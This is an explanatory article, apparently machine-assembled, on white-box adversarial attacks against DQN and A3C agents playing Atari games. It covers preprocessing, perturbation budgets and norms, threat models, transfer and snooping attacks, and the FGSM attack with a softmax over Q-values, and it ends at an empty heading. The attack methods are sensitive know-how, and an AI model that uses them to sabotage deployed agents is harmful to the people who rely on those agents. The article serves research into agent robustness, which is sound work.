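# White-box adversarial attacks on DQN and A3C agents that play Atari games

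## Atari games, the two agents and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial attack on a game-playing agent alters the images the agent receives, often by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the agent picks bad actions. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly on Atari video games, and mostly on neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Most of this work uses agents trained with one of two methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) or asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). The agent under attack, called the victim, has finished training, so its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns images into actions, no longer change. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute everything the network computes.

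The standard example comes from Pong, a simple table-tennis game. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) shows a DQN agent while the ball is in play. The agent chooses a good action on the original input. When the attacker adds a perturbation computed from one gradient of the network, the agent chooses a different action, misses the ball and loses the point. The perturbation is so small that rounding to the nearest grey level removes it, so the attacked input is identical to the original when saved as an ordinary 8-bit image or shown on an 8-bit screen.

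An attack harms a player only if it changes an action that affects the outcome, so its timing matters as much as the change it causes. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) gives a second Pong example. Perturbing the input at time step 84 of an episode, when the ball is close to the paddle, makes the victim move down instead of up and eventually miss. The same kind of perturbation at time step 25, when the ball is far away, does the victim no harm.

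### The Arcade Learning Environment

These experiments run in the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built to test whether a single learning method could cope with many different games (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The software wraps Stella, an open-source emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 console with a 1.19 MHz processor, 128 bytes of working memory and cartridges that typically held 2 to 4 kilobytes. Its screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, plus a button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions. For each game, the environment also lists the smaller set of actions needed to play it.

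The agent sends an action, the emulator advances, and the environment outputs an observation (one screen image) and a reward, typically the change in the game's score since the last frame. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game. The return is the undiscounted sum of the episode's rewards, so it equals the final score. In Pong, the agent gets +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, and the game ends when one side has 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and 21.

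Score is an imperfect measure of good play. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting the same small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the goal. This is a serious problem for measuring intelligence, but less so for studying attacks, because the attacked agent was trained to raise its score and a lower score means it is doing that task worse.

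### From the screen to the network

The network receives processed images rather than the raw screen. The agent chooses an action and repeats it for several frames, usually four, before choosing again. At 60 frames a second, a four-frame repeat gives 15 decisions a second. The console also drew some objects only on every other frame and relied on the slow fade of old television tubes to hide the flicker. To keep such objects from vanishing, it is common to merge two successive frames into one image, as the 2015 version of DQN did.

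Huang and colleagues next remove colour by converting each image to luminance, a single brightness value per pixel. They then shrink the image to 84 × 84 pixels and rescale the values so that black is 0 and white is 1. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the first DQN paper, instead reduced the greyscale screen to 110 × 84 pixels and cut out an 84 × 84 square around the playing area, because the available code accepted only square images.

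Finally, the network receives the last four processed images stacked as one input. In Pong, a single image shows where the ball is, but it takes more than one to show where the ball is heading. The agent makes one decision every four frames, so the stack covers about a fifth of a second of play. Each image stays in the stack for four decisions, moving back one place each time. The stack holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, which an attacker can alter.

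Because of the rescaling, a perturbation can change the network's input without changing the original image. An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, so on the scale from 0 to 1 neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. The network calculates with decimal fractions and accepts any value in between. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, so it can exist only after the conversion from 8-bit pixels, inside the program that feeds the network.

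### DQN

A DQN outputs a Q-value for every action in one pass. A Q-value is the network's estimate of the future reward from taking an action now and playing well afterwards. The policy, the rule that turns an input into an action, is to take the action with the largest Q-value.

Nobody can tell the network what the right Q-values are. Training instead uses a condition that correct values must satisfy, the Bellman equation:

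Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current situation, a the action, r the immediate reward, s′ the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ is just below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a point won 50 decisions from now is worth about 0.6 of a point today. The difference between the two sides of the equation is the error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce its square. Suppose the network gives "up" a Q-value of 0.50, the agent moves up, no one scores, and the highest Q-value at the next step is 0.60. The right-hand side is then 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594, so training moves the estimate for "up" from 0.50 towards 0.594.

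Training on one frame at a time tends to go wrong because successive frames are nearly alike and the data change whenever the agent's behaviour does. For example, an agent that prefers going left will learn mostly about the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues therefore kept the most recent million frames in a replay memory and trained on random batches of 32. They also made the agent explore, with only random actions at first and one random action in ten after the first million frames. The 2015 version added a second copy of the network, updated less often, to compute the right-hand side of the equation, so that the target would not change with every step of learning.

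Game scores differ widely in scale, so during training Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. A DQN agent trained this way doesn't learn that some rewards are worth more points than others. An attacker who uses its Q-values to decide which mistake would do the most damage therefore also misses these differences, even though the return, which measures the damage, counts the actual points.

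The 2013 network beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Its 2015 successor had three convolutional layers (layers that scan an image with small filters) instead of two. Machado and colleagues describe it as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of Atari games. Most later work on attacks starts from the 2015 network.

### A3C and A2C

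A3C learns the policy directly, without Q-values. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept DQN's input processing and convolutional layers but gave the network two kinds of output, an actor and a critic. The actor computes a number z for each action, and a softmax converts these numbers into probabilities by dividing each exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all actions. The critic produces a single number V(s), which estimates the future reward from the present situation and is not tied to a particular action. The actor and critic share all layers below their outputs.

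The critic exists to judge the actor. The agent plays up to five actions, and the algorithm then adds up the rewards it received, discounted, together with the critic's estimate for everything that lies beyond. From this sum it subtracts what the critic had expected at the start:

A = r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹·rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ·V(sₖ) − V(s₀)

The result is the advantage. Training raises the action's probability if the advantage is positive, meaning the action went better than expected, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Training also moves the critic's estimate towards the sum that the agent actually obtained. A small extra term in the training objective favours policies that keep their probabilities spread out, because an actor that becomes certain too early stops trying other actions.

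A3C has no replay memory. In the Atari experiments, sixteen threads each played their own copy of the game and updated one shared set of weights without waiting for one another, hence "asynchronous". Because the sixteen games are at different points, they supply the variety that DQN gets from its memory. The method was also fast. Across 57 games, the simplest version of A3C reached a mean score of 496.8 per cent after four days on 16 processor cores, on a scale where 100 is a human player, while DQN reached 121.9 per cent after eight days on a graphics card.

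The averages don't show how the agents compare on individual games. On Pong, in games started from positions in human play, the same A3C agent averaged 5.6 points and DQN averaged 16.2. Any comparison of how much an attack lowers the two agents' scores must therefore account for what each scored without the attack.

The two policies also respond differently to a perturbation. A DQN victim takes the action with the largest Q-value, so a perturbation has no effect at a given step unless it changes which action that is. An A3C victim normally samples its action from the actor's probabilities, so any shift of probability towards a bad action does some harm on average, even if the best action remains the most likely. The critic isn't used to choose actions during play, but an attacker who has the weights can still read its estimate.

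Many later papers attack A2C instead. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Transportation Research* (2020) describes A2C as OpenAI's synchronous, deterministic variant of A3C.

In A2C, the parallel copies of the game all play the same number of steps, wait for one another, and contribute to one joint update. "Deterministic" describes this training procedure, but a trained A2C policy still gives probabilities, as A3C's does. Both methods produce a network of the same form, so a formula for attacking one applies unchanged to the other, though the two are not necessarily equally vulnerable. Huang and colleagues note that the training algorithm and even the random starting weights influence which situations an agent meets while it learns, and that two agents that play the same game may come to rely on quite different features of the screen.

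### Perturbations, budgets and norms

The idea of an adversarial perturbation comes from image classification, where researchers found that tiny, well-chosen changes to a photograph could make a network mislabel it. Random noise of the same size usually has little effect. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, applies this contrast to agents, defining a high-sensitivity direction as one along which a small step sharply lowers the expected return, while a step of equal length in a random direction barely changes it.

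Write x for the stacked input and η for the perturbation, both lists of 28,224 numbers. The victim receives x + η. Without some limit on η the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could paint the whole screen black. The limit is the budget, ε, and it needs a measure of size, called a norm. Three are in use:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. Under a budget of ε = 0.001, every one of the 28,224 values may move, but none by more than 0.001.
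- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root.
- The ℓ1 norm is the total change, the sum of all the individual changes regardless of sign.

To compare the three attackers, Huang and colleagues limited each to the size of a perturbation that changes every input value by ε. For d input values, this limit is ε√d in Euclidean length and εd in total change. With d = 28,224, ε = 0.001 allows a length of 0.168 or a total change of about 28.2.

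These limits allow very different perturbations. Under the ℓ∞ limit, an attacker spreads a faint pattern over the whole input. Under an ℓ1 limit of 28.2, an attacker can leave nearly all the values unchanged and turn 28 from black to white, seven in each of the four images. In Pong, the ball is a small bright block on a plain background, so changing a few pixels is enough to create a false one. In Huang and colleagues' second Pong picture, the best perturbation under the ℓ1 limit draws a fake ball below the real one, and the victim misses. A person might well notice the second ball. The norm measures arithmetic size, and a small enough ε guarantees an invisible change only under the ℓ∞ limit. Unless stated otherwise, ε here means the ℓ∞ limit, the largest change allowed per input value.

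### Why Atari became the test

A DQN is built much like an image classifier, with convolutional layers at the bottom and one output per action at the top, where a classifier has one per label. A method that pushes a photograph across the boundary between two labels will therefore also push a game screen across the boundary between two actions. In 2017 both founding groups adapted methods from work on classifiers. Huang and colleagues used a one-step method, and Lin and colleagues used a slower and more exact one. The agent also has few actions to choose from, between 4 and 18 in the seven games of the first DQN paper, so an attacker can target the action the agent ranks lowest or try them all. An attacker can't list every action for a robot arm that sets its joints to any angle.

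An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier outputs the wrong label, but no one knows the correct action for each frame of Seaquest, so the game score serves as the measure of success instead. Korkmaz observes that a perturbation that changes the victim's action does not necessarily make it perform worse, and that the final reward is the only objective measure of a policy's performance. Lin and colleagues also judge an attack by how much it reduces the reward. Atari games provide this score automatically in every episode, so no one has to define good play.

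Convenience probably mattered as much as any principle in the choice of Atari games. Bellemare and colleagues released the environment and their benchmark agents as open code, and other groups have since put trained networks online. By 2017 hundreds of papers had used the environment, so researchers could attack the same agents that others were trying to improve. The emulator can run up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times real time, and finishes a five-minute episode in about three seconds, not counting the time the network needs.

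The emulator can also save its complete state and restore it later. An experimenter can therefore play the same moment twice, once clean and once perturbed, and attribute any difference to the perturbation or to the victim's own random choices. An attacker who plans ahead can try out one future, rewind and try another, but cannot try every possible future, even with a perfect copy of the game. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that exploring every possible sequence of actions over a single second, with 18 actions at each of 60 frames, would take about 10⁷⁵ simulation steps.

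### What the games leave out

Atari screens are flat and sparse, with a palette of 128 colours, and even researchers who champion the games concede that they are far simpler than modern ones. A network that has learned to find one bright block on a dark background may be easier or harder to mislead than one that has learned to interpret a street scene, and experiments on Atari games alone cannot show which. Korkmaz also worries about the field's dependence on this one set of environments. If they have a systematic flaw, it can steer research for years, and some of the features that make agents fragile may come from the games' images rather than from any one training method.

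These experiments also involve no camera. The victim receives pixel values from a program, and the attacker changes those values directly. A physical sensor would introduce noise, rounding and changes in angle and light, any of which might destroy a perturbation of a quarter of a grey level. Huang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both mention that paint on a road or a traffic sign might confuse a self-driving car. They cite work on physical objects, but their own experiments perturb only game images.

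Researchers have done most to fix the third limitation, which is that the original environment is deterministic. Every game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm they call the Brute, which records everything it has tried and follows the best path found so far. In the unmodified environment, it averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN.

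Their remedy was the sticky action. At every time step there is a fixed chance, 25 per cent in their tests, that the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent can choose the new action again at the next step, so the delay is usually short, but a memorised sequence no longer works. On Asterix, the Brute's score fell to 308 and DQN's slipped to 3,123. On Space Invaders, DQN's score barely changed, going from 673 to 687.

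That result also supports the study of attacks, although the experiment was not designed for that purpose. An agent that played from memory would be immune to any change in the pixels, because it would not be using them. DQN kept its score when it could not rely on memorised actions, so it must have been responding to the screen.

Older ways of adding randomness are weaker. A common one has the agent do nothing for a random number of frames at the start of each episode. This has no effect in Freeway, and in every game the play is deterministic again once those frames have passed. In a deterministic game, an attacker who has a DQN's weights can rehearse a whole episode in advance and know exactly what will happen, because the agent's inputs determine its choices and those choices determine the game's response. Ten test episodes from the same starting state would also be identical, so their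 average score would be no more informative than the score from one episode. The first attack papers appeared a few months before the revised environment.

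## What a white-box attacker knows and can change

An attacker who knows the agent's weights can use them to find harmful changes to the pixels, but also needs a way to get the altered pixels into the agent's input. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work published between 2021 and 2025, lists five targets for an attack: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. The attacks on Atari agents that began with Huang and colleagues target the observations. The attacker changes only the images on their way to the network and leaves the game, the score and the weights alone.

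### What the weights reveal

An attacker who has the weights can run their own copy of the victim's network on any input. If the victim is a DQN agent, the attacker can tell from the Q-values which action it will take. If the victim is an A3C agent, the attacker can see the action probabilities and the critic's estimate V(s), but can't be sure which action the agent will sample.

The attacker can also use the copy to compute gradients. A gradient lists how fast one output changes as each input value changes. If the gradient of the Q-value for "up" has an entry of −2 for one pixel, brightening that pixel by 0.001 lowers the Q-value by about 0.002. One backward pass through the network computes all 28,224 entries, so the attacker doesn't have to test pixels one at a time. The same method works for an action's probability, V(s), or any smooth formula built from these outputs.

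Choosing the perturbation that most lowers the critic's value estimate, V(s), is a poor way to attack an A3C victim. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Given an altered input, the critic estimates how good the situation would be if that input were accurate. But the game's actual state has not changed, so the harm depends on the action the victim takes in that state. A perturbation can lower the estimate a great deal without changing the action. The paper's clearest example uses Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, and an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later actor-critic method. The agent averaged a reward of 5,271 when unattacked and 5,495 under perturbations chosen to lower V, so that attack did not reduce its reward. The strongest attack that did not use the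 trained critic reduced the average to 884.

The game's rules and the screen that will follow each action are in the emulator, not in the agent's weights. To compare an A3C victim's possible mistakes using the critic, an attacker would need to know the state each action leads to and apply V to each of those states. DQN's Q-values do estimate the return from each action, but on the assumption that the agent plays well from the next step on, which is false if the attacker strikes at every step.

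An attacker may also have a copy of the emulator, which is a separate advantage from knowing the victim's networks. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) assume a white-box attacker who knows the networks but has no copy of the emulator and cannot reset the game or return to an earlier point in it.

### The game continues from its true state

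Zhang and colleagues formally defined this kind of attack by extending the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process, (S, A, B, R, p, γ), adds B, which gives, for every state s, the set B(s) of inputs that the attacker may substitute for s. The attacker is a function ν that picks an input ν(s) from B(s).

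In their Atari experiments the allowed set is the ℓ∞ budget:

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }, with ε = 1/255

One step of play then runs as follows:

1. The game is in state s.
2. The attacker replaces s with ν(s).
3. The victim chooses an action a with probability π(a | ν(s)), where π is its policy.
4. The game moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and pays the reward R(s, a, s′).

The victim chooses its action from the perturbed observation ν(s), but the game applies that action to the true state s. In Pong, suppose the ball is heading above the paddle and a perturbation makes the victim choose "down". The paddle moves down from its true position, and the ball continues on its true path. The next screen shows both correctly, so the attacker must perturb it too to cause another mistake. But the paddle now has further to travel, so the victim may miss the ball even if the attacker does nothing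 more.

The expected discounted reward of a victim under attack satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · Ṽ(s′) ]

The attacker appears only inside the policy, so a fixed victim and a fixed attacker together behave like a single agent that plays worse. Ṽ measures that agent's performance. Minimising Ṽ over B(s) at every state gives the most harmful attacker against a fixed victim.

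A policy's value under attack, Ṽ, can be very different from its value without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues show this with a three-state toy environment in which the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An attacker who presents the first state as the second, and the other two as the first, makes this policy choose the wrong action every time, so it gets no reward. A policy that picks actions at random ignores its input, so the same attacker has no effect on it and it still gets some reward.

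The definition assumes that ν is deterministic, depends only on the current state and does not change during play. This fits an attacker who computes each perturbation from the current input and fixed weights, but not one who may perturb only 50 frames per episode, because that attacker's choice also depends on how many frames it has already perturbed. Zhang and colleagues leave the study of attackers with memory to future work.

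### Stored images and new ones

The formal definition treats the input as a single object, but the input is a stack of four images, three of which the agent already had at its previous decision. An attacker who takes the gradient with respect to the whole stack, as Huang and colleagues did, gets a perturbation for all four images. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, object that applying this perturbation means manipulating the agent's memory. They instead alter each image once, as it arrives.

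The table shows the difference over four successive decisions. The processed images are numbered o1, o2 and so on, and the attack begins when o4 arrives. Each p or q is a separate pattern, the size of one image, that the attacker adds.

| Decision | Whole stack altered | Only the newest image altered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | o1+p1, o2+p2, o3+p3, o4+p4 | o1, o2, o3, o4+q4 |
| 5 | o2+p5, o3+p6, o4+p7, o5+p8 | o2, o3, o4+q4, o5+q5 |
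| 6 | o3+p9, o4+p10, o5+p11, o6+p12 | o3, o4+q4, o5+q5, o6+q6 |
| 7 | o4+p13, o5+p14, o6+p15, o7+p16 | o4+q4, o5+q5, o6+q6, o7+q7 |

In the middle column, the agent receives four versions of image o4, perturbed with p4, p7, p10 and p13. The attacker adds twelve of the sixteen patterns to images that had already arrived. In the right-hand column, o4 keeps the pattern it arrived with, and the agent stores the altered image and reuses it in later decisions. By the seventh decision, all four images carry perturbations, although the attacker has changed nothing inside the agent.

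Altering the whole stack also makes the budget ambiguous. Hussenot and colleagues point out that, depending on the implementation, the attacker may perturb the same image several times because the stacks overlap. If the program restores the clean images before each decision, every version of o4 stays within ε of the original. If it instead adds each new pattern to the already altered image, o4 contains the sum of four patterns by the seventh decision and may differ from the original by as much as 4ε. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.004, slightly more than one grey level.

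An attacker who perturbs only new images can choose just 84 × 84 = 7,056 values at each decision instead of 28,224, and the perturbations on the three older images were chosen for earlier decisions. Hussenot and colleagues still did severe damage this way to Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines several later improvements, on Space Invaders. A budget of a tenth of a grey level, about 0.0004 on the scale from 0 to 1, cut the return by more than half, and twice that budget reduced the agent to the level of random play. Huang and colleagues needed 0.001 to halve the score in many of their tests, but they attacked different agents, so we can't tell from these results how much strength an attack loses when it leaves stored images alone.

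The newest-image attack also fits the formal definition less well, because the victim's input depends on images that are no longer part of the current state, which the assumption about ν rules out. At decision 7, for example, o4 still carries the pattern that the attacker computed at decision 4 from a stack containing o1, o2 and o3. An attacker can avoid this problem by preparing one fixed pattern before play and adding it to every image. The problem did not arise in Zhang and colleagues' Atari tests, because they trained their agents on single images without stacking.

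Tekgul and Marchal assume that the attacker can read the agent's memory but not write to it. They argue that anyone able to rewrite it wouldn't need adversarial perturbations, since overwriting the stored images would ruin the agent's play anyway. This is a strong argument about real intruders, but a weaker objection to a laboratory test that alters the whole stack to learn how sensitive the network is to small changes anywhere in its input.

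A real attacker also has to compute each perturbation before the next frame. A single gradient is fast enough for Atari, although Hussenot and colleagues thought that computing a new perturbation for every image might take too long. In Pong, Tekgul and Marchal measured 1.3 milliseconds for a one-gradient perturbation against DQN and 2.1 against A2C, with about 16 milliseconds available between frames. Methods that solve an optimisation problem for each image are much slower. Experimenters can pause the game in an emulator, so a published score under attack doesn't show that the attack could run live.

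### Changes smaller than a grey level

An attacker who alters only new images still needs access to the agent's program to make changes smaller than one grey level, because the attacker must make them after the program converts pixel values to decimals. For example, a perturbation of 0.001 would raise a pixel value of 120 to 120.255, but an 8-bit pixel can only store whole numbers.

Changing pixels by a tenth of a grey level, which was enough against Rainbow, also requires access to the agent's preprocessing. Hussenot and colleagues describe their attacker as standing between the game and the agent, but their attack still needs this access.

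The program shrinks the raw screen from 33,600 pixels to 7,056, so each processed value draws on about five screen pixels. If the program averages those pixels and keeps the decimals, changing one of them by a whole level changes the processed value by a fraction of a level. If it rounds after shrinking, most of these fractional changes disappear. In both cases, an attacker working on the raw screen has far less freedom than one who can set all 28,224 inputs separately.

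Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, or one grey level. The attack took ten gradient steps per image, and it made an ordinary DQN agent that had won every Pong game 21 to 0 lose every game by the same score. An attacker could write a perturbation of this size into an 8-bit version of the processed image if every value changed by a full level or not at all. But Zhang and colleagues applied theirs to decimal values, so their result doesn't show that a rounded version would work as well.

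### Attacking without the weights

An attacker without the weights can train another network, compute perturbations on it, and hope they also work on the victim. Researchers call this transfer. Huang and colleagues tested it on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, with agents trained by DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which, like A3C, learns the policy directly.

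Huang and colleagues gave the attacker two levels of knowledge. In transfer across policies, the attacker knows the training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, can train on the game, and lacks only the victim's random starting weights. In transfer across algorithms, the attacker also doesn't know the training algorithm or its settings, and uses a network trained with a different algorithm. They trained five agents for each game and algorithm, kept at most three of the best, and tried every pairing of attacker's network and victim. Some combinations of game and algorithm, such as Seaquest with A3C, produced only one agent good enough to keep, so transfer across policies couldn't be tested there.

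Huang and colleagues found that attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the victim. Perturbations computed on the victim's own network did the most harm, those computed on another network trained with the same algorithm did less, and those computed on a network trained with a different algorithm did the least. For most games, even this last kind lowered the score significantly, especially with larger perturbation budgets.

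Perturbations limited by their total change (the ℓ1 norm) were an exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they worked nearly as well across algorithms as with full access. This is probably because such a perturbation can draw a meaningful game object, like the false ball in Pong. Any competent Pong agent has to track the ball, however it learned to play, whereas the effect of a faint pattern spread over the whole screen depends more on the details of one network's weights.

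Both transfer attackers could train an agent on the victim's game. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed that as well. Their attacker has neither the weights nor the game, and can only watch the victim play. It always sees the images and can alter them, and depending on the test it may also see the victim's actions, its rewards, or both. From these recordings the attacker trains a substitute network on a task related to the victim's:

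- With images alone, a "psychic" network learns to predict the next image.
- With images and rewards, an "assessor" learns to predict the future reward.
- With images and actions, an "imitator" learns to predict the victim's next action.

Inkawhich and colleagues chose DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest as victims. Ordinary agents lost much of their score under small random noise, so the researchers trained the victims with such noise to ensure any damage came from the design of the perturbation. They then perturbed every time step, using gradients from each substitute, and compared the results with those from a full agent trained on the same game.

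The imitators did about as much damage as that agent in all four games. The assessors generally needed a larger budget to match it. The psychics were usually weaker still, but in Breakout they roughly equalled the others. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to Breakout's predictability. They argue that most movement on its screen results from the agent's play, so learning to predict the next image is close to learning the agent's policy. In Pong, by contrast, the opponent's paddle also moves, and Seaquest has many moving fish.

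So watching a victim's actions can replace access to its game. It doesn't fully replace access to its weights, because the attack used for comparison also relied on transfer, and Huang and colleagues found such attacks weaker than white-box ones. The experiment also included no A3C or A2C victims. A similar result for them is plausible, since PPO also has an actor and a critic, but it is untested.

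Inkawhich and colleagues expected that, without the victim's weights, an attack that takes several gradient steps would beat the one-step version, but they found it unimpressive in comparison despite the extra computation. They attribute this to the repeated steps fitting the perturbation too closely to the substitute network, so that it exploits peculiarities the victim doesn't share.

### White-box access as a worst case

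Anyone can get white-box access to an agent whose trained network has been released. Tekgul and Marchal, for example, downloaded and attacked the networks that Zhang and colleagues had released. A company that deploys an agent would normally keep its weights private, so an attacker would have to steal them or get them from an insider. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin's *CopyCAT* (2019), a reworked version of their study, argues that the white-box setting is realistic because an attacker could train substitute models and transfer the attack. The transfer results only partly support this, since an attack built on a substitute usually does less damage for the same budget.

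Control over the input may be harder to get than the weights, and attackers without the weights need it just as much. Inkawhich and colleagues imagine a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, where the agent chooses the actions. Someone who intercepts that link could alter the images without changing the agent's program. They could alter new images but not those already stored. If the link carried 8-bit images, the smallest change they could make to a pixel would be one grey level.

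Evaluators assume white-box access mainly to find out how badly an agent can fail. An agent that is safe only while its weights stay secret could fail as soon as they leak. Zhang and colleagues add that sensor errors could cause a disaster even without an attacker. If some small error within B(s) would cause one, searching with the weights is a practical way to find it.

Full access allows the strongest attacks, but an experiment may still use a weak one. The attack on V, for example, left the Humanoid agent's score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore run several attacks on each walking robot and judge it by the lowest reward. This reward is only an upper limit on what the agent would score against the best possible attacker, because a better search within the same budget might lower it further.

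## The one-step gradient attack

The cheapest white-box attack computes one gradient and takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A classifier learns by lowering a loss, a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. Training computes how the loss depends on the weights and changes the weights so that the loss falls. FGSM leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss depends on the input values, and changes those so that the loss rises:

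η = ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

Here x is the input, y the label, θ the weights and J the loss. ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to x, and sign replaces each entry of that gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Every input value with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, regardless of the gradient's size.

### The victim's own choice as the label

A game screen doesn't come with a correct action to use as y, so Huang and colleagues used the action the victim agent rated highest. They assumed that a trained agent plays well, which makes this action a reasonable substitute for the correct one. They note that researchers had already done the same with image classifiers when the attacker didn't know the true label.

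Against an A3C victim, one decision under attack goes like this:

1. The attacker runs the victim's network on the stacked input x and reads off the action probabilities.
2. The attacker picks the most probable action, a*.
3. The attacker computes the cross-entropy loss against that action, J = −log p(a*).
4. A backward pass gives the gradient of J for each of the 28,224 input values.
5. The attacker keeps the signs, multiplies them by ε, adds the result to x and passes x + η to the victim.

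If the victim gives "up" a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. A perturbation that cuts the probability to 0.4 raises the loss to 0.92.

Lowering the probability of one action must raise the others, and the gradient determines which ones. Write z for the numbers that the actor computes before the softmax. The gradient of the loss is then

∇ₓ J = Σ p(b) · ∇ₓ ( z(b) − z(a*) )

where the sum runs over every rival action b. The attack tries to close the gap between each rival and the preferred action, and it weights each rival by that rival's current probability. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for "up", 0.2 for "stay" and 0.1 for "down". Closing the gap between "stay" and "up" then counts twice as much as closing the gap between "down" and "up".

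This formula doesn't measure how much reward the victim would lose by choosing a different action. If the victim's preferred action was poor, the attack may push it towards a better one. Switching actions may also make no difference. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, checked Pong's six actions by hand and found that they have only three effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays put. FGSM can therefore shift probability from one action to another that moves the paddle in the same way.

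Implementations also differ in whether they clip the altered input, forcing each pixel back into the valid range. A black pixel has the value 0, and lowering it by 0.001 gives a negative number that no screen could produce. The FGSM code in CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, has an option to clip, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), but Huang and colleagues' formula doesn't include this step. In a game with a black background, such as Space Invaders, clipping would cancel every downward change to the background, so two programs that both run FGSM at ε = 0.001 may apply rather different perturbations.

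### A softmax for DQN

Step 3 fails against a DQN victim. The DQN's policy gives the action with the largest Q-value a probability of 1, so the loss is −log 1 = 0. A slight change to a pixel doesn't change which action has the largest Q-value, so the loss stays 0. The exception is at inputs where two actions tie. The choice jumps from one action to the other there, so no gradient exists. The gradient is zero almost everywhere else, so its signs are zero and the attacker adds nothing. *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (2025) reports the same near-zero gradient for a DQN agent that adjusts radiotherapy plans.

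Huang and colleagues got around this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

p(a) = exp( Q(a)/T ) / Σ exp( Q(b)/T )

The sum runs over all actions, and T is the temperature, which they fixed at 1. Only the attacker uses these probabilities, and the victim still takes the action with the largest Q-value.

With the temperature included, the gradient becomes

∇ₓ J = (1/T) · Σ p(b) · ∇ₓ ( Q(b) − Q(a*) )

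The factor 1/T is positive, so taking signs removes it. The temperature matters only because it changes the weights p(b). For an invented victim with Q-values of 0.50 for "up", 0.48 for "stay" and 0.30 for "down", the weights work out as follows:

| Temperature | p(up) | p(stay) | p(down) | Rival weight on "stay" | Rival weight on "down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.335 | 0.329 | 50% | 50% |
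| 1 | 0.357 | 0.350 | 0.293 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.419 | 0.069 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.881 | 0.119 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

At T = 1, the attacker puts nearly half the weight on "down", although "down" is ten times as far behind "up" as "stay" is. A lower temperature concentrates the attack on the second-ranked action, which is the easiest to bring about. But the network estimates that choosing "stay" lowers the victim's return by only 0.02, while choosing "down" lowers it by 0.20. A low temperature therefore makes the victim more likely to change its action but less likely to change to a much worse one. Which effect matters more will depend on the game.

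T = 1 is also an arbitrary choice. If the same agent's Q-values were ten times as large, T = 1 would produce the weights that the table gives for T = 0.1. If the temperature is too low, the gradient vanishes again. At T = 0.0001, for example, the probability of "stay" is about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Later experiments kept the softmax, including those in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which compares several attacks on DQN and A2C agents.

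### Three limits on the same gradient

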